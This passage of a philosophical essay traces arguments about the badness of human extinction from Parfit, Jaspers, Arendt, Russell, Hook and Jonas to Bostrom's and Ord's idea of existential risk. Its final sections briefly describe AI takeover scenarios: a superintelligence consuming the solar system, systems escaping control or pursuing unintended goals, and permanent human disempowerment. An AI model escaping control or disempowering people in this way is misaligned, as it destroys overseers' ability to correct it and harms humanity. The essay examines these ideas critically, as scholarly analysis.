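Parfit gave another reply, which he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries waste that will poison people in 300 years. The policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and after a few generations it has changed who is born. The people it poisons would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong. Something besides harm to particular people must therefore matter.

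Defenders of person-affecting views have an answer to both cases. The philosopher Johann Frick compares having children to making promises. Someone who makes a promise ought to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. Similarly, we may have to ensure that anyone who lives after us lives well, without having any reason to ensure that there is anyone after us. This explains why the couple should avoid having the miserable child and the government should not bury the waste, but it leaves open whether there should be people at all.

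The drawback of this view is that the happiness of future people would give us no reason to prefer a flourishing world to an empty one. Frick himself argues that we should instead preserve humanity because it is valuable in itself, much as people value a language or a species without adding up the benefits to individuals. The opposing view, that every additional happy life makes the world better, also has a drawback. It implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and never found a theory that avoided it to his satisfaction. It seems reasonable to give future lives some weight without treating Sagan's total as an exact measure of what is at stake.

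### Whether only the manner of extinction matters

A different objection accepts that extinction would be terrible, but only because of how it would happen. Torres calls this the equivalence view because it equates the badness of extinction with the badness of the pain, fear and early death that would bring it about. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a similar view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She asks which principles people could reasonably reject, and argues that existing people have good grounds to complain about suffering, dying early and the distress of knowing that the end is near, while people who are never born have no complaint.

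Schell's sterilised world is a poor test of this view, because the substance sterilises people without their consent. Sidgwick's childless generation is a fairer test, provided that everybody chooses freely and the last people live out their lives comfortably. On the equivalence view, nobody has done anything wrong and nothing bad has happened, whereas Sidgwick's utilitarian would call the choice not to have children the worst of crimes.

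Many people will find Sidgwick's verdict absurdly harsh, since each of these people has only done what anyone may do. But one can regret the outcome without blaming anybody. If the last inhabitants of an island all decide to leave, nobody has acted wrongly, and it can still be sad that their language will die. A defender of the equivalence view could explain the regret in Scheffler's way, by saying the last generation would miss having successors. This explanation doesn't quite work if they don't mind having none, and an observer may still think the end of all music, friendship and curiosity is a loss.

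The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it might seem, because both sides agree that killing eight billion people would be a crime far worse than any in history. They disagree over whether it would be much worse than killing 7.92 billion, and so over how much governments should spend on measures such as food stores and refuges that would save only the last few million people.

### Those who would welcome extinction

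Some pessimists accept that extinction would end everything the others want to save, and welcome it. The German writer Ulrich Horstmann published *Das Untier* ("The Beast") in 1983, when the peace movement in West Germany was at its height. He argued that history is a long slaughter in which our species has been arming itself for its own extinction, and proposed that it use its nuclear weapons to complete the process. His later work suggests that he meant this seriously, though some critics took the book for satire. Horstmann looked forward to a double death, first of human bodies and then of all memory of them. Anders and Schell feared almost exactly this, but he presented it as a return to the peace of lifeless matter.

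Horstmann went further than Hartmann, who had expected people in the remote future to agree to reject existence. Horstmann wanted people to use the weapons they already had, and most of the victims would not have agreed. A pessimist doesn't have to accept Horstmann's proposal. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm, but that people who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to live. He would prefer humanity to die out gradually as people stop having children.

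Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses it. On this view, an empty world has an advantage and no corresponding drawback. A critic can ask why the two should differ. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists, then the absence of pleasure can apparently also be bad when nobody exists.

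Pessimists are right that Sagan's calculation assumes the 500 trillion future lives would be good on the whole. If they would be bad, the same multiplication makes extinction a vast relief. Most people say in surveys that they are fairly satisfied with their lives. Benatar replies that they have adapted to their misfortunes and remember the past as better than it was. He may be right about some of them, but he needs a reason to trust his own assessment of their lives over theirs.

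Schell wrote that only a generation that believed it possessed "final, absolute truth" could conclude that it had reason to end human life. This is the best reply to Horstmann, because nobody could correct the mistake if humanity died out and the pessimists were wrong. If they turn out to be right, later generations can still decide to have no children. Horstmann's proposal would probably also fail by his own standards. A war with existing weapons would cause suffering on a scale that even he might have hesitated to add to history, and would most likely leave survivors who went on having children.

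## Whether any cause could justify risking everyone

Few people have shared Horstmann's wish for humanity to end, but many more have thought that some things are worth a risk of extinction. During the Cold War the usual example was freedom. A Western country could lower the risk of nuclear war by giving in to the Soviet Union, or defend its freedom by threatening a war that might kill everyone.

### Jaspers on sacrifice

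Jaspers hoped that an inner change would spare people this choice, but he still thought they had to be ready for it. He called sacrifice "the foundation of true humanity" because he believed people are most fully human when they aim at something beyond staying alive. Anyone who admires a martyr accepts this about one person, but Jaspers applied it to the whole species. In a passage that Bousquet quotes, he wrote that "individual life as well as all life" can be staked for "the life that is worth living".

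Jaspers followed Hannah Arendt's analysis of totalitarianism and thought that both its Nazi and Soviet forms negated the human potential for freedom. He therefore considered totalitarianism as great a danger as the bomb, and refused to get rid of the bomb "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life". Agamben finds it peculiar that Jaspers treated the two as equally deadly.

How tyranny compares with extinction depends on how long the tyranny would last. If a tyranny falls after 80 years, later generations can live freely, but extinction leaves no later generations. The two are equally bad only if the tyranny is permanent, or if it changes people so deeply that nobody afterwards wants to be free. Jaspers could not easily assume either, because he also held that the future is open and that human beings are always changing. He could have argued instead that avoiding a serious chance of a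 very long tyranny is worth a small chance of extinction. This weaker claim would have been enough for his purposes and is much harder to dismiss.

He also moved too quickly from sacrificing one life to risking everyone's. A woman who dies for freedom gives up her own life, but a government that risks a nuclear war for freedom stakes the lives of infants, people in neutral countries, and those of its own citizens who would rather live under a dictator than die.

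### Hook and Russell

By 1958 Russell thought that if the only alternatives were nuclear war and Communist rule of the world, the West should accept Communist rule. The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist who had become a fierce anti-communist, attacked this view in *The New Leader*, a political magazine, where the two men debated it.

In his autobiography, Russell recalled that Hook considered Russian rule so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, which may be far better than the past as long as people survive. He gave the example of the Mongol Empire. Genghis Khan, who died in 1227, was notorious for slaughter, yet by 1260 the emperor was his grandson Kublai, whom Russell thought admirable. Russell conceded that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own preference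 for survival rested on hope rather than on a logical argument.

Hook (1962) explained in *Partisan Review* why he did not share this hope. People who resisted Hitler, he pointed out, could count on countries that were still free or still fighting. Under a Communist government that alone had nuclear weapons, there would be no such countries. The government, with a weapon Russell's Mongols did not have, could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People who had disarmed because nobody could survive a nuclear attack would then have the same reason to obey.

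The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, only 33 years after the exchange, and no foreign army brought it down. This supports Russell, because it shows that a nuclear-armed dictatorship can decay from within. But it doesn't test Hook's case, because Soviet citizens could compare their lives with those of people in free countries, and their government had to compete with those countries. The North Korean regime, which is much better at keeping its people from making the comparison, has lasted since 1948. No tyranny has ever ruled the whole world, so nobody knows how long one would last.

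Russell's summary was also a little unfair. In the 1962 essay, Hook called the choice between war and surrender "patently absurd", since the balance of terror had so far prevented both and might last until the two sides agreed on controlled disarmament. He warned that a West that gave up its weapons might end up "both Red and Dead". Irving Kristol had similarly argued in The Spectator (1958) that people who gave up liberty to survive might not survive anyway. Hook also thought it sheer dogmatism to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. Later evidence on fallout and famine mostly supports him, though it also suggests that billions of people could die. If he was right that some people would survive, he was defending a risk of mass death rather than extinction, and he needed a much weaker argument than Jaspers did.

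Hook reminded his readers that Russell had once urged the West to use its atomic monopoly to threaten the Kremlin. Russell had a fair defence against this apparent inconsistency, because in the 1940s he mostly expected an atomic war to leave survivors, and by 1958 he no longer did.

### Arendt's objection

Arendt had described totalitarianism more darkly than almost anyone, yet she rejected the conclusion that Jaspers drew from her work. In *Europe and the Atom Bomb*, Arendt (1954) argued that people can be brave only if they know that others like them will live on. Everyone has to die, so a person can reasonably give her life for something that will outlast her, such as a free city. She thought the old choice between liberty and death stopped making sense once a war might leave nobody alive, because no one would be left to enjoy the liberty that people had died for.

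Arendt (1962) returned to the subject in the same issue of *Partisan Review* as Hook. She traced the slogan "better dead than red" to the ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that a person who loses his freedom loses his nature too. She doubted that any of the liberals who repeated the slogan believed this. But she thought "better red than dead" was no better, since it meant signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it. She suspected that neither side quite meant what it said, which fits Hook and Russell rather well. In her view, people who preferred death privately expected civilisation to survive the war, while people who preferred submission privately expected slavery to be bearable.

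Arendt's view of tyranny was closer to Russell's than to Hook's, because it implied that tyranny can end as long as there are children. She ended later editions of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* with the thought that every birth is a new beginning, which no regime can wholly prevent.

Her objection works against anyone who would choose certain extinction over servitude, but it is weaker against someone who would accept a small risk of extinction. If resisting a tyrant carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity, then 999 times in a thousand there will be people to enjoy the freedom. Parents who flee a dictatorship in a small boat with all their children risk the end of the family for the sake of its freedom. They may be reckless, but their choice is not senseless. Condemning every such gamble with humanity requires a further principle that treats the species differently from a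 family, a city or a nation.

### Jonas's ban on wagers

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who, like Arendt and Anders, had studied under Heidegger, tried to supply this principle. Grelz (2026), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that Anders anticipated Jonas by more than twenty years, but Jonas developed the idea into a system.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture that became the first chapter of his main book, Jonas (1972) argued that earlier moral rules dealt with people who live at the same time. His example was Kant's test of whether one could consistently will everybody to act alike. Jonas replied that one can will without contradiction that humanity should one day end, or that people now alive should be happy even if this means no one lives later, so consistency can't show that such a choice is wrong. He proposed a new imperative, that people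 should act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". One of his other versions is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addressed the imperative to governments more than to individuals, because only collective action has effects on this scale.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas added that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad ones. His reasons were partly practical. A large undertaking can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. Evolution takes small steps and so can survive its mistakes, but technology takes large ones. Technical developments also become harder to stop as they proceed, so people are freest to refuse them at the beginning, when they know least. Jonas also proposed a "heuristics of fear", because people often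 discover what they value only when they picture losing it. *Brave New World*, for example, can teach readers what they care about in human life by making them recoil from a world without it. He wrote that a prophet of doom whose warning prevents the disaster should not be ridiculed for being wrong.

Jonas derived his ban from this. He accepted some risk to other people's interests, since nearly everything people do creates it. He even allowed a statesman to stake his nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, but not to achieve a great good, since people can live without the highest good but not with the worst evil. But he held that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in a wager, in the translation quoted by Dinneen (2014) in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. A statesman may therefore not use a means that could destroy humanity, even to save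 his country.

Jaspers believed that totalitarian rule destroys what makes people human, so he could have claimed that the words "or the essence" make Jonas's ban forbid surrender as much as war. Jonas answered this concern in a passage that Chernilo (2017) quotes in *Responsibility*. He wrote that keeping humanity in existence matters most, because its existence "will always offer a new chance to the human essence". Russell had the same hope, but Jonas stated it with more confidence.

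### Why there should be human beings

Jonas still had to explain why humanity ought to exist. He did not want to appeal to the rights of the unborn, who do not exist and so can't have any. According to an article in Philosophy World Democracy, he wanted a responsibility for the future that did not depend on rights or on anything later people might do in return. If he succeeded, he avoided Schell's puzzle about whom extinction would wrong.

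Jonas began with biology. A living thing stays alive only by constantly exchanging its matter with its surroundings, and he took this to mean that even the simplest organism has a purpose, its own survival. Nature therefore contains purposes. He claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and "infinitely superior" to a world without any, and that what is good in this way ought to exist. He also held that human beings, the only creatures able to take responsibility for the others, must do so because they can. Since nobody can carry out that duty in a world without people, he concluded that their first duty is to make sure that there are people.

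Critics object that Jonas derives values from facts. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Organisms keep themselves alive, and perhaps their survival is good for them. But the smallpox virus also multiplied whenever it could, and few people think doctors wronged it by eradicating it. Jonas's last step is doubtful too. A night watchman has duties while he has the job, but it doesn't follow that there must always be night watchmen. Chernilo, though sympathetic to Jonas, finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in his direct appeal to nature for moral norms.

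Jonas replied that his critics were assuming what they needed to prove. Nobody can derive an "ought" from nature if nature is only matter in motion, but he thought philosophers had borrowed that picture from the natural sciences, where it was a working assumption, and turned it into a dogma. The complaint is reasonable, but it shows only that nature might contain values, not that it does. Jonas seems to have known this. In an endnote that Dinneen highlights, he called his axiom "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", since it exploits people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. In the 1972 lecture he described the claim that there ought always to be people as persuasive but impossible to demonstrate. Most readers probably share the preference, but Horstmann and Benatar do not, and Jonas offers little that would persuade them.

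### One choice under three rules

An invented example shows what Jonas's ban requires and how it compares with two other ways of deciding. Suppose a government faces a tyrant who wants to rule the world. If it resists, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that kills everyone; otherwise, people stay free. If it submits, there is no chance of extinction but a 50 per cent chance of a very long worldwide tyranny.

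A government that obeys Jonas has to submit. But the example unrealistically assumes that submission is perfectly safe, which favors Jonas's rule. A tyrant would keep his bombs, his generals might fight over the succession, and Hook's "both Red and Dead" would remain possible. If the chance of extinction after submission were 1 in 10,000, the rule would forbid both options. Jonas could amend it to require whichever option carries the smallest risk of extinction. The government would then have to submit, even if the risks differed by only one in a billion. It would have to accept a thousand years of tyranny to avoid a danger far smaller than that of an asteroid.

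Schell reached a similar position by treating extinction as an infinite loss. He granted that the chance of extinction might be only a fraction, but argued that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. In the example, a 0.001 chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the government must not resist. But if submission carries even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, its expected loss is also infinite, and the two options are equally bad. The same is true of every policy with any chance of ending humanity, which is probably every policy. If Schell meant only that the loss is enormous, the government has to weigh the probabilities again.

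The government can weigh resisting against submitting by comparing expected values, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, each free year is worth the same, and years under the tyranny are worth nothing. Resisting would then lose an average of 1,000 years, a thousandth of the future, while submitting would lose an average of half the length of the tyranny. The government should therefore resist if the tyranny would last more than 2,000 years and submit if it would be shorter.

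This calculation at least shows that Hook and Russell disagreed mainly about how long a world tyranny would last. But nobody knows how long it would last, and the other numbers are just as uncertain. The break-even point falls from 2,000 years of tyranny to 20 if humanity would last only 10,000 years, or if it would last a million years but the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000. If life under the tyranny is half as good as life in freedom, instead of worthless, the break-even point doubles. A government could get either answer from assumptions that nobody could refute, and would be tempted to pick the ones that suited it. Expected value is the most useful of the three methods for finding out what people disagree about, but it would be foolish to let the result decide whether to risk a war.

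The example also allows only two options, whereas Hook and Arendt both insisted that governments usually have more. If every rule gives a bad answer to a choice between extinction and tyranny, people have a strong reason to act early enough to avoid that choice.

### Deterrence and later generations

Jeff McMahan, who had reviewed Schell's book, took up the question in a 1986 essay, "Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations". A failure of deterrence might prevent later generations from existing, but that is a strong reason to abandon deterrence only if doing so would make extinction less likely. If one side disarmed, there could be no exchange between two large arsenals, but the other side might be more willing to use its weapons, and a frightened country might rearm in a hurry during a crisis. Someone who cares about later generations has to compare the chance of extinction under each policy,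 and knowing how much is at stake does not show which chance is smaller.

Later generations would also have to live under any tyranny that lasted, so concern for them gives reasons on both sides. On a strict person-affecting view, though, their non-existence is no loss. Because of the non-identity problem, a tyranny would not make the people born under it worse off either, as long as their lives were worth living. Most of the future then no longer counts, and the government has to compare eight billion deaths with the misery of people already alive. In the invented example, the risk of war amounts to eight million expected deaths, against an even chance that eight billion people lose their freedom. Some people who would never risk the whole human future might find that a closer decision.

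### Whether Jonas's ethics favours tyranny

Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which he thought ordinary fear could prevent, than about slow damage from production, consumption and population growth. He doubted that democracies could deal with this damage, because elected governments answer to living people and, as he said in 1972, "the non-existent has no lobby". In the 1979 book he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might be better at imposing austerity. He suggested that its leaders might have to deceive the public with something like Plato's noble lie, a false story that rulers tell for the citizens' good. He also thought that Marxism, once rid of its utopian hopes, was better than capitalism at getting people to make sacrifices.

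Several critics assume Jonas meant what he wrote. According to Dinneen, Kerry Whiteside objects that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state, and argues that Jonas's reliance on experts whom most people can't understand leads to authoritarian rule. Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the noble lie self-contradictory because it forces on people a responsibility that should arise from their freedom.

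Jonas's reply has to come largely from the book. In it, he examined actual communist governments and discussed their failings. He wanted people to accept limits "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and kept deception as a last resort. He also wondered whether lying to people underestimated them, and called it "the better hope" that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few. Dinneen builds a fuller defence on such passages. He argues that Jonas's talk of tyranny is itself an example of the heuristics of fear, a picture of what people will get if they don't restrain themselves in time.

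The words "freely if possible" support this reading, but a person who says "compelled if necessary" is accepting compulsion as well as warning of it. Dinneen himself asks whether there has ever been a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny. The Soviet government, which had experts and no need to win elections, diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. By the time that government fell, the sea had lost more than half its water.

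The proposal also fits badly with Jonas's principles. He wanted humanity to continue because people can take responsibility, and in 1972 he had warned against drugs and other techniques that would turn "responsible subjects" into "programmed behavior systems". A government that lied to its people about why they had to make sacrifices would be doing something similar. Jonas could defend such a government only by hoping it would not last, which is how Russell defended submission.

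## How the idea passed from the bomb to existential risk

Jonas worried more about factories and consumption than about bombs, and he was not the first to look beyond nuclear war. According to The New York Review of Books, Russell predicted in a letter to Einstein that biological warfare would eventually pose the same threat of extinction. But for most of the Cold War, nuclear war overshadowed the other dangers so completely that few people needed a general name for them all. Ord (2020) recalls in *The Precipice* that philosophers discussed the new questions as "nuclear ethics", and that the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. The writers who revived it started from a list of dangers, most of which had nothing to do with the bomb.

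### John Leslie's list

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie drew up an early list of this kind in *The End of the World* (1996). He considered nuclear and biological war, pollution, disease, comets, exploding stars, physics experiments that might go wrong, and machines that might replace people. He also included philosophical doctrines, such as Schopenhauer's pessimism, that could persuade people not to care whether humanity survives. He thought humanity had perhaps a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries.

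Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, first proposed by the physicist Brandon Carter, which reaches a conclusion about extinction without mentioning any cause. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. A woman who thinks of herself as a random member of everyone who will ever live is a thousand times more likely to be about the 100-billionth person if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. If she had put the chance of the earlier end at 1 per cent, she should now raise it to about 91 per cent.

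Many critics deny that she can treat herself as a random member of a group that includes people who don't exist yet. Others point out that a larger total would also make her more likely to exist at all, by the same factor of a thousand, which would cancel the effect exactly. Philosophers still disagree. Whether or not the argument is sound, it is very different from that of Anders, who reasoned from what one kind of weapon could do.

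### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2002) named the new subject in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims could recover. The theft of a car affects one person, who can recover from it, while genocide destroys a whole people. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines existential risks more briefly, as risks that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential" (quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*).

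Both definitions cover more than extinction. Bostrom called a sudden extinction a bang. In a crunch, human life continues, but people never become "posthuman", his word for beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman society gradually loses almost everything we value. Ord divides the possibilities more simply into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which nobody can escape.

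The idea of what would be lost also changed. Sagan counted the people who would never live. Bostrom and Ord instead compare the actual future with the best possible ones, so an existential catastrophe can occur without anyone dying. If people farmed contentedly for ten million years and never developed further, Bostrom would call it an existential disaster, of a kind he names technological arrest. This judgement about what people ought to become is controversial, but readers can easily accept it without noticing because it is part of the definition. Jonas might have reached almost the opposite verdict. He wanted "genuine human life" to continue, and he would probably have seen remaking human beings as a way to lose it.

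Bostrom also replaced the idea of a power with the idea of a risk. He counts the first atomic test, in 1945, as the first man-made existential risk because some people had feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though he knows this was physically impossible. For him, a risk exists whenever people can't rule out the outcome with the knowledge they have. Nuclear war is therefore an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure that some people would recover from it.

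Bostrom's sense of existential risk depends on what people know, which is sensible for making decisions because people can act only on what they know. But it supports a weaker claim than Anders's that people had acquired a new power. A risk in Bostrom's sense can shrink when somebody finishes a calculation, as Bethe did at Los Alamos, though nothing else in the world has changed.

### Choosing which danger to reduce first

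Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity was unworkable because almost every policy carries some risk of extinction. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. People who follow it can compare two risky policies instead of rejecting both.

For the invented government that faced a tyrant, resistance carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, and submission carried an even chance of a very long worldwide tyranny. Bostrom counts a tyranny as an existential disaster only if humanity never recovers from it. The risk of existential disaster from submitting was therefore half the chance that the tyranny, once established, would be permanent. Under Maxipok, the government should resist if that chance was above 1 in 500 and submit if it was below.

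This is clearer than anything Jaspers or Hook offered, but it shares a fault with the amended version of Jonas's rule. Under either, a tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then fell would count for nothing against a tiny difference in the chance of extinction. Bostrom could reject that result, since he says that Maxipok is not absolute and that there are other moral aims, but he would then need a way to weigh those aims against Maxipok.

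Maxipok also affects how people spend money. Bostrom thought a million dollars could transform research on existential risk but would make little difference if spent on world peace. In his rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out, the deliberate misuse of self-replicating microscopic robots, which nobody had built, came first and nuclear war came second. He described nuclear war and asteroid strikes as "mere preludes" to the dangers of the twenty-first century.

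*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk unnecessarily high, and so demoted the great violence of the past to a lesser category. He did write that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also wrote that a disaster humanity can recover from may still be unacceptable and very serious. This answers the charge that he was indifferent to such disasters, but people who use his categories to decide what to fund will still give a lower priority to preventing the next genocide.

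### What Bostrom took from earlier writers

Several of Bostrom's remarks could have come from the philosophers of the bomb. He suspects that people's fear does not match the size of the danger, which was Anders's main theme. Like Jonas, he argues that people can't rely on trial and error when the first error may be the last. He insists on precaution despite uncertainty, as Schell did.

There is little sign that he got these ideas from them. None of the 104 entries in his 2002 paper's bibliography is by Anders, Jaspers, Arendt, Jonas, Russell, Schell, Sagan or Parfit. His nuclear-age material came from strategists, politicians and entertainers. He cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, and Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war was "somewhere between one out of three and even". He repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that a nuclear war was certain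 and everyone would die in it. He recommends the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* for a sense of what extinction might be like.

Bostrom's most obvious philosophical influence is Leslie, whose book he calls excellent and recommends on both the dangers and the ethics of extinction. Older arguments may have reached him through Leslie or general culture. But people who think hard about the same problem often notice the same things, which is probably enough to explain why his arguments resemble the older ones. Ord took more interest in the subject's history. He calls existential risk a highly influential idea of the twentieth century and relies most on English-speaking predecessors, such as Russell, Schell, Sagan and Parfit.

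### What political thought might add

In a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) argues that researchers on existential risk drew on physics, economics, computer science and moral philosophy but largely ignored history and political theory. As a result, they overlooked earlier work and believed they were almost alone in studying the subject. Hecker quotes Bostrom's 2009 remark that there had recently been "three serious books and one major paper" on it, and a similar remark by the astronomer Martin Rees.

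In Hecker's view, these researchers treat the future as a technical problem of finding the best outcome that technology allows, and seldom ask how this way of thinking affects people's idea of themselves. Heidegger did ask, and answered that modern technology leads people to regard everything as material to order and control. But he took no particular interest in extinction, and Hecker concludes that he cannot help here, because he would have seen even the wish to save the species as another attempt at mastery. Hecker finds Arendt and Anders more useful because they kept Heidegger's suspicion of technology but also wanted people to act. They located the danger in the kind of imbalance that Anders called the Promethean gap.

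Hecker also claims that existential-risk research aims to save humanity by "a logic that cannot make sense of this concept". This goes too far, because a researcher can work to prevent a pandemic without a theory of what humanity is, just as a doctor can save a patient without a theory of what a person is. The criticism works better against the word "potential", since somebody has to decide which futures would fulfil humanity's potential, and that decision is as much political as technical.

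Bostrom's advice on the use of force illustrates what the missing political thought might have added. He imagined that one laboratory had developed the microscopic robots, others would soon follow, and no defence existed. If a country refused to regulate the robots and persuasion failed, he thought other states would have to use force, even though that country had attacked nobody. He called this "a responsibility that must not be abrogated".

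Bostrom may be right in the case he describes. But in a real case, the state that estimates the danger would also carry out the attack, perhaps against a rival it already wanted to weaken. Arendt or Scarry would have asked at once who was entitled to decide. Bostrom gave a kind of answer fourteen years later, in his work on the unilateralist's curse. If several states can each launch a preventive war, the one that most overestimates the danger is likely to start it.

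### Moynihan and Torres on the history

Hecker doubts that existential-risk research is as new as its practitioners think, and historians also disagree about the age of the idea. Moynihan looks for its roots in Enlightenment science, which undermined the old confidence that nothing could be lost forever. According to Hear This Idea, Kant said he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. If many worlds have minds, the loss of one species matters less. Fossils challenged this confidence, but scholars long explained them away as jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals. Even the naturalist John Ray, who saw that they came from living things, thought the unfamiliar species must survive in some unexplored region.

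Moynihan also gives probability theory an important role. The first systematic writers on probability dealt with games of chance, which people can repeat as often as they like. The clergyman Thomas Bayes showed how to revise a probability in light of evidence, in an essay published in 1763, after his death. His successors came to treat probability as a degree of belief, which they could assign to something that had never happened. Bostrom's definition of risk depends on this view of probability.

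Torres emphasises sudden changes. Torres's book *Human Extinction* describes several besides the shift that followed the Bravo test. In the 1850s physicists concluded that the Earth would one day become too cold for life. In the 1980s scientists began to accept that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, which meant that nature could also destroy a species without much warning. Around 2000, a few writers began to fear technologies that did not exist yet.

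The two accounts explain different parts of the idea, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moynihan explains how people came to believe that extinction would be final and a loss, while Torres explains when they came to believe that living people could cause it. In the early nineteenth century Lord Byron imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. He understood that humanity might end and that people might prevent it, but in that passage he did not consider that they might cause it.

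Torres overstates how sudden the change of 1954 was, but the later shifts help explain how the idea spread beyond the bomb. A general category of dangers needed more than one example, and asteroid impacts provided a second that scientists took seriously. The end of the Cold War then made nuclear war seem less urgent.

### When a machine does the killing

Bostrom's 2002 list already included a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far more intelligent than people. In his example, one of its makers asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer to do so, killing that person.

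In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes that writers on AI often treat as one: extinction, a collapse that destroys any chance of restoring a viable civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. In the third, people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back, though they might still be alive and even prosperous. This could happen without any disaster, if people kept handing decisions to machines until they could no longer take them back.

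The Sienickis also describe several ways to reach these outcomes. An AI system might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, or do what a malicious person wanted. Companies might release unsafe systems through carelessness or fear of their competitors. None of these routes requires a machine that hates people. The Sienickis give no probability of extinction, and they note that evidence for one step, such as a system escaping control, is not evidence for the rest.

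If someone uses an AI system to kill everyone, a living person ends the human future, just as if they had used the bomb. The answer is less clear if the makers of an AI system release it and it kills everyone against their wishes. They would have caused the end of humanity, much as a zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open causes the deaths that follow. But they would not have chosen it, and many people would hesitate to call it omnicide, a word that suggests human killers.

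Sartre's idea of daily consent applies poorly to a system that nobody can control. Nuclear weapons aren't launched until somebody gives the order, so the people in charge can refuse again each day. With an uncontrollable system, the makers' last real choice would be whether to release it, and nobody could renew or withdraw that choice afterwards. Blanchot's phrase about a power that is not in our power was an exaggeration when applied to the bomb, but it would be literally true of such a system.

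Permanent disempowerment would not end humanity, because later generations would still be born. But people alive today might decide how those generations live, and Bostrom and Ord could both count the result as an existential catastrophe.

Conversely, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. He wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines that killed every human being and went on to build a civilisation of great value. The people they killed would have lost just as much as if nothing had replaced them. Someone who finds comfort in machine successors is confident that the loss will be made good, much as eighteenth-century naturalists expected nature to produce human beings again.

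### Anders and the AI laboratories

Some recent readers have applied Anders to AI. In the magazine Compact, Robert Bellafiore observes that employees of the leading AI companies warn that their own products could destroy humanity, but keep building them. He thinks this would not have surprised Anders. Eatherly treated the Hiroshima flight as another job, and an engineer might treat releasing a model that turns against its creators the same way.

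The comparison is only partly right. Eatherly did not know what the bomb was, while the engineers Bellafiore has in mind have described the danger themselves, so they have less claim than he did to be guiltlessly guilty. Their problem looks more like the one Dupuy identified, of knowing about a catastrophe without believing in it. Some may believe in it fully and still think that a competitor would build the same system less carefully. Whether or not they are right about their competitors, better imagination would not necessarily change their minds.

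Bellafiore makes more original use of Anders's idea of Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel because their machines are better made than they are. He suggests this shame is part of the appeal of merging with machines. If he is right, this matters for Bostrom's definition, because what Bostrom counts as fulfilling humanity's potential might look to Anders like a wish to stop being human. But Bellafiore offers no evidence about what motivates people who hope for a posthuman future, and wanting to avoid disease and early death is hardly a sign of shame.

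### What past false alarms show

Torres wrote in 2023 that Russell and Einstein were right to worry on the evidence they had, but that the fear of total extinction proved exaggerated. Killing everyone is difficult, because people live in Antarctica, Siberia, the Amazon and the middle of the Pacific. Torres guessed from this history that warnings of extinction by AI are exaggerated too, but admitted that no number of failed prophecies can guarantee that the next one will fail.

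This argument from the record is rather weak. Suppose someone believes that about one in ten serious scientific warnings of extinction is correct, and is about as confident in that estimate as if she had seen ten cases. One more false alarm should lower her estimate to one in eleven. A thousand more would lower it to about one in a thousand, but nearly all the failed prophecies in history were religious, and they are little evidence of how reliable physicists or computer scientists are.

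A common reply is that any record of extinction warnings that people can consult will contain only false alarms, because if a warning had come true, nobody would be left to read it. Bostrom made a similar point about natural disasters when he warned against taking too much comfort from our species' long survival.

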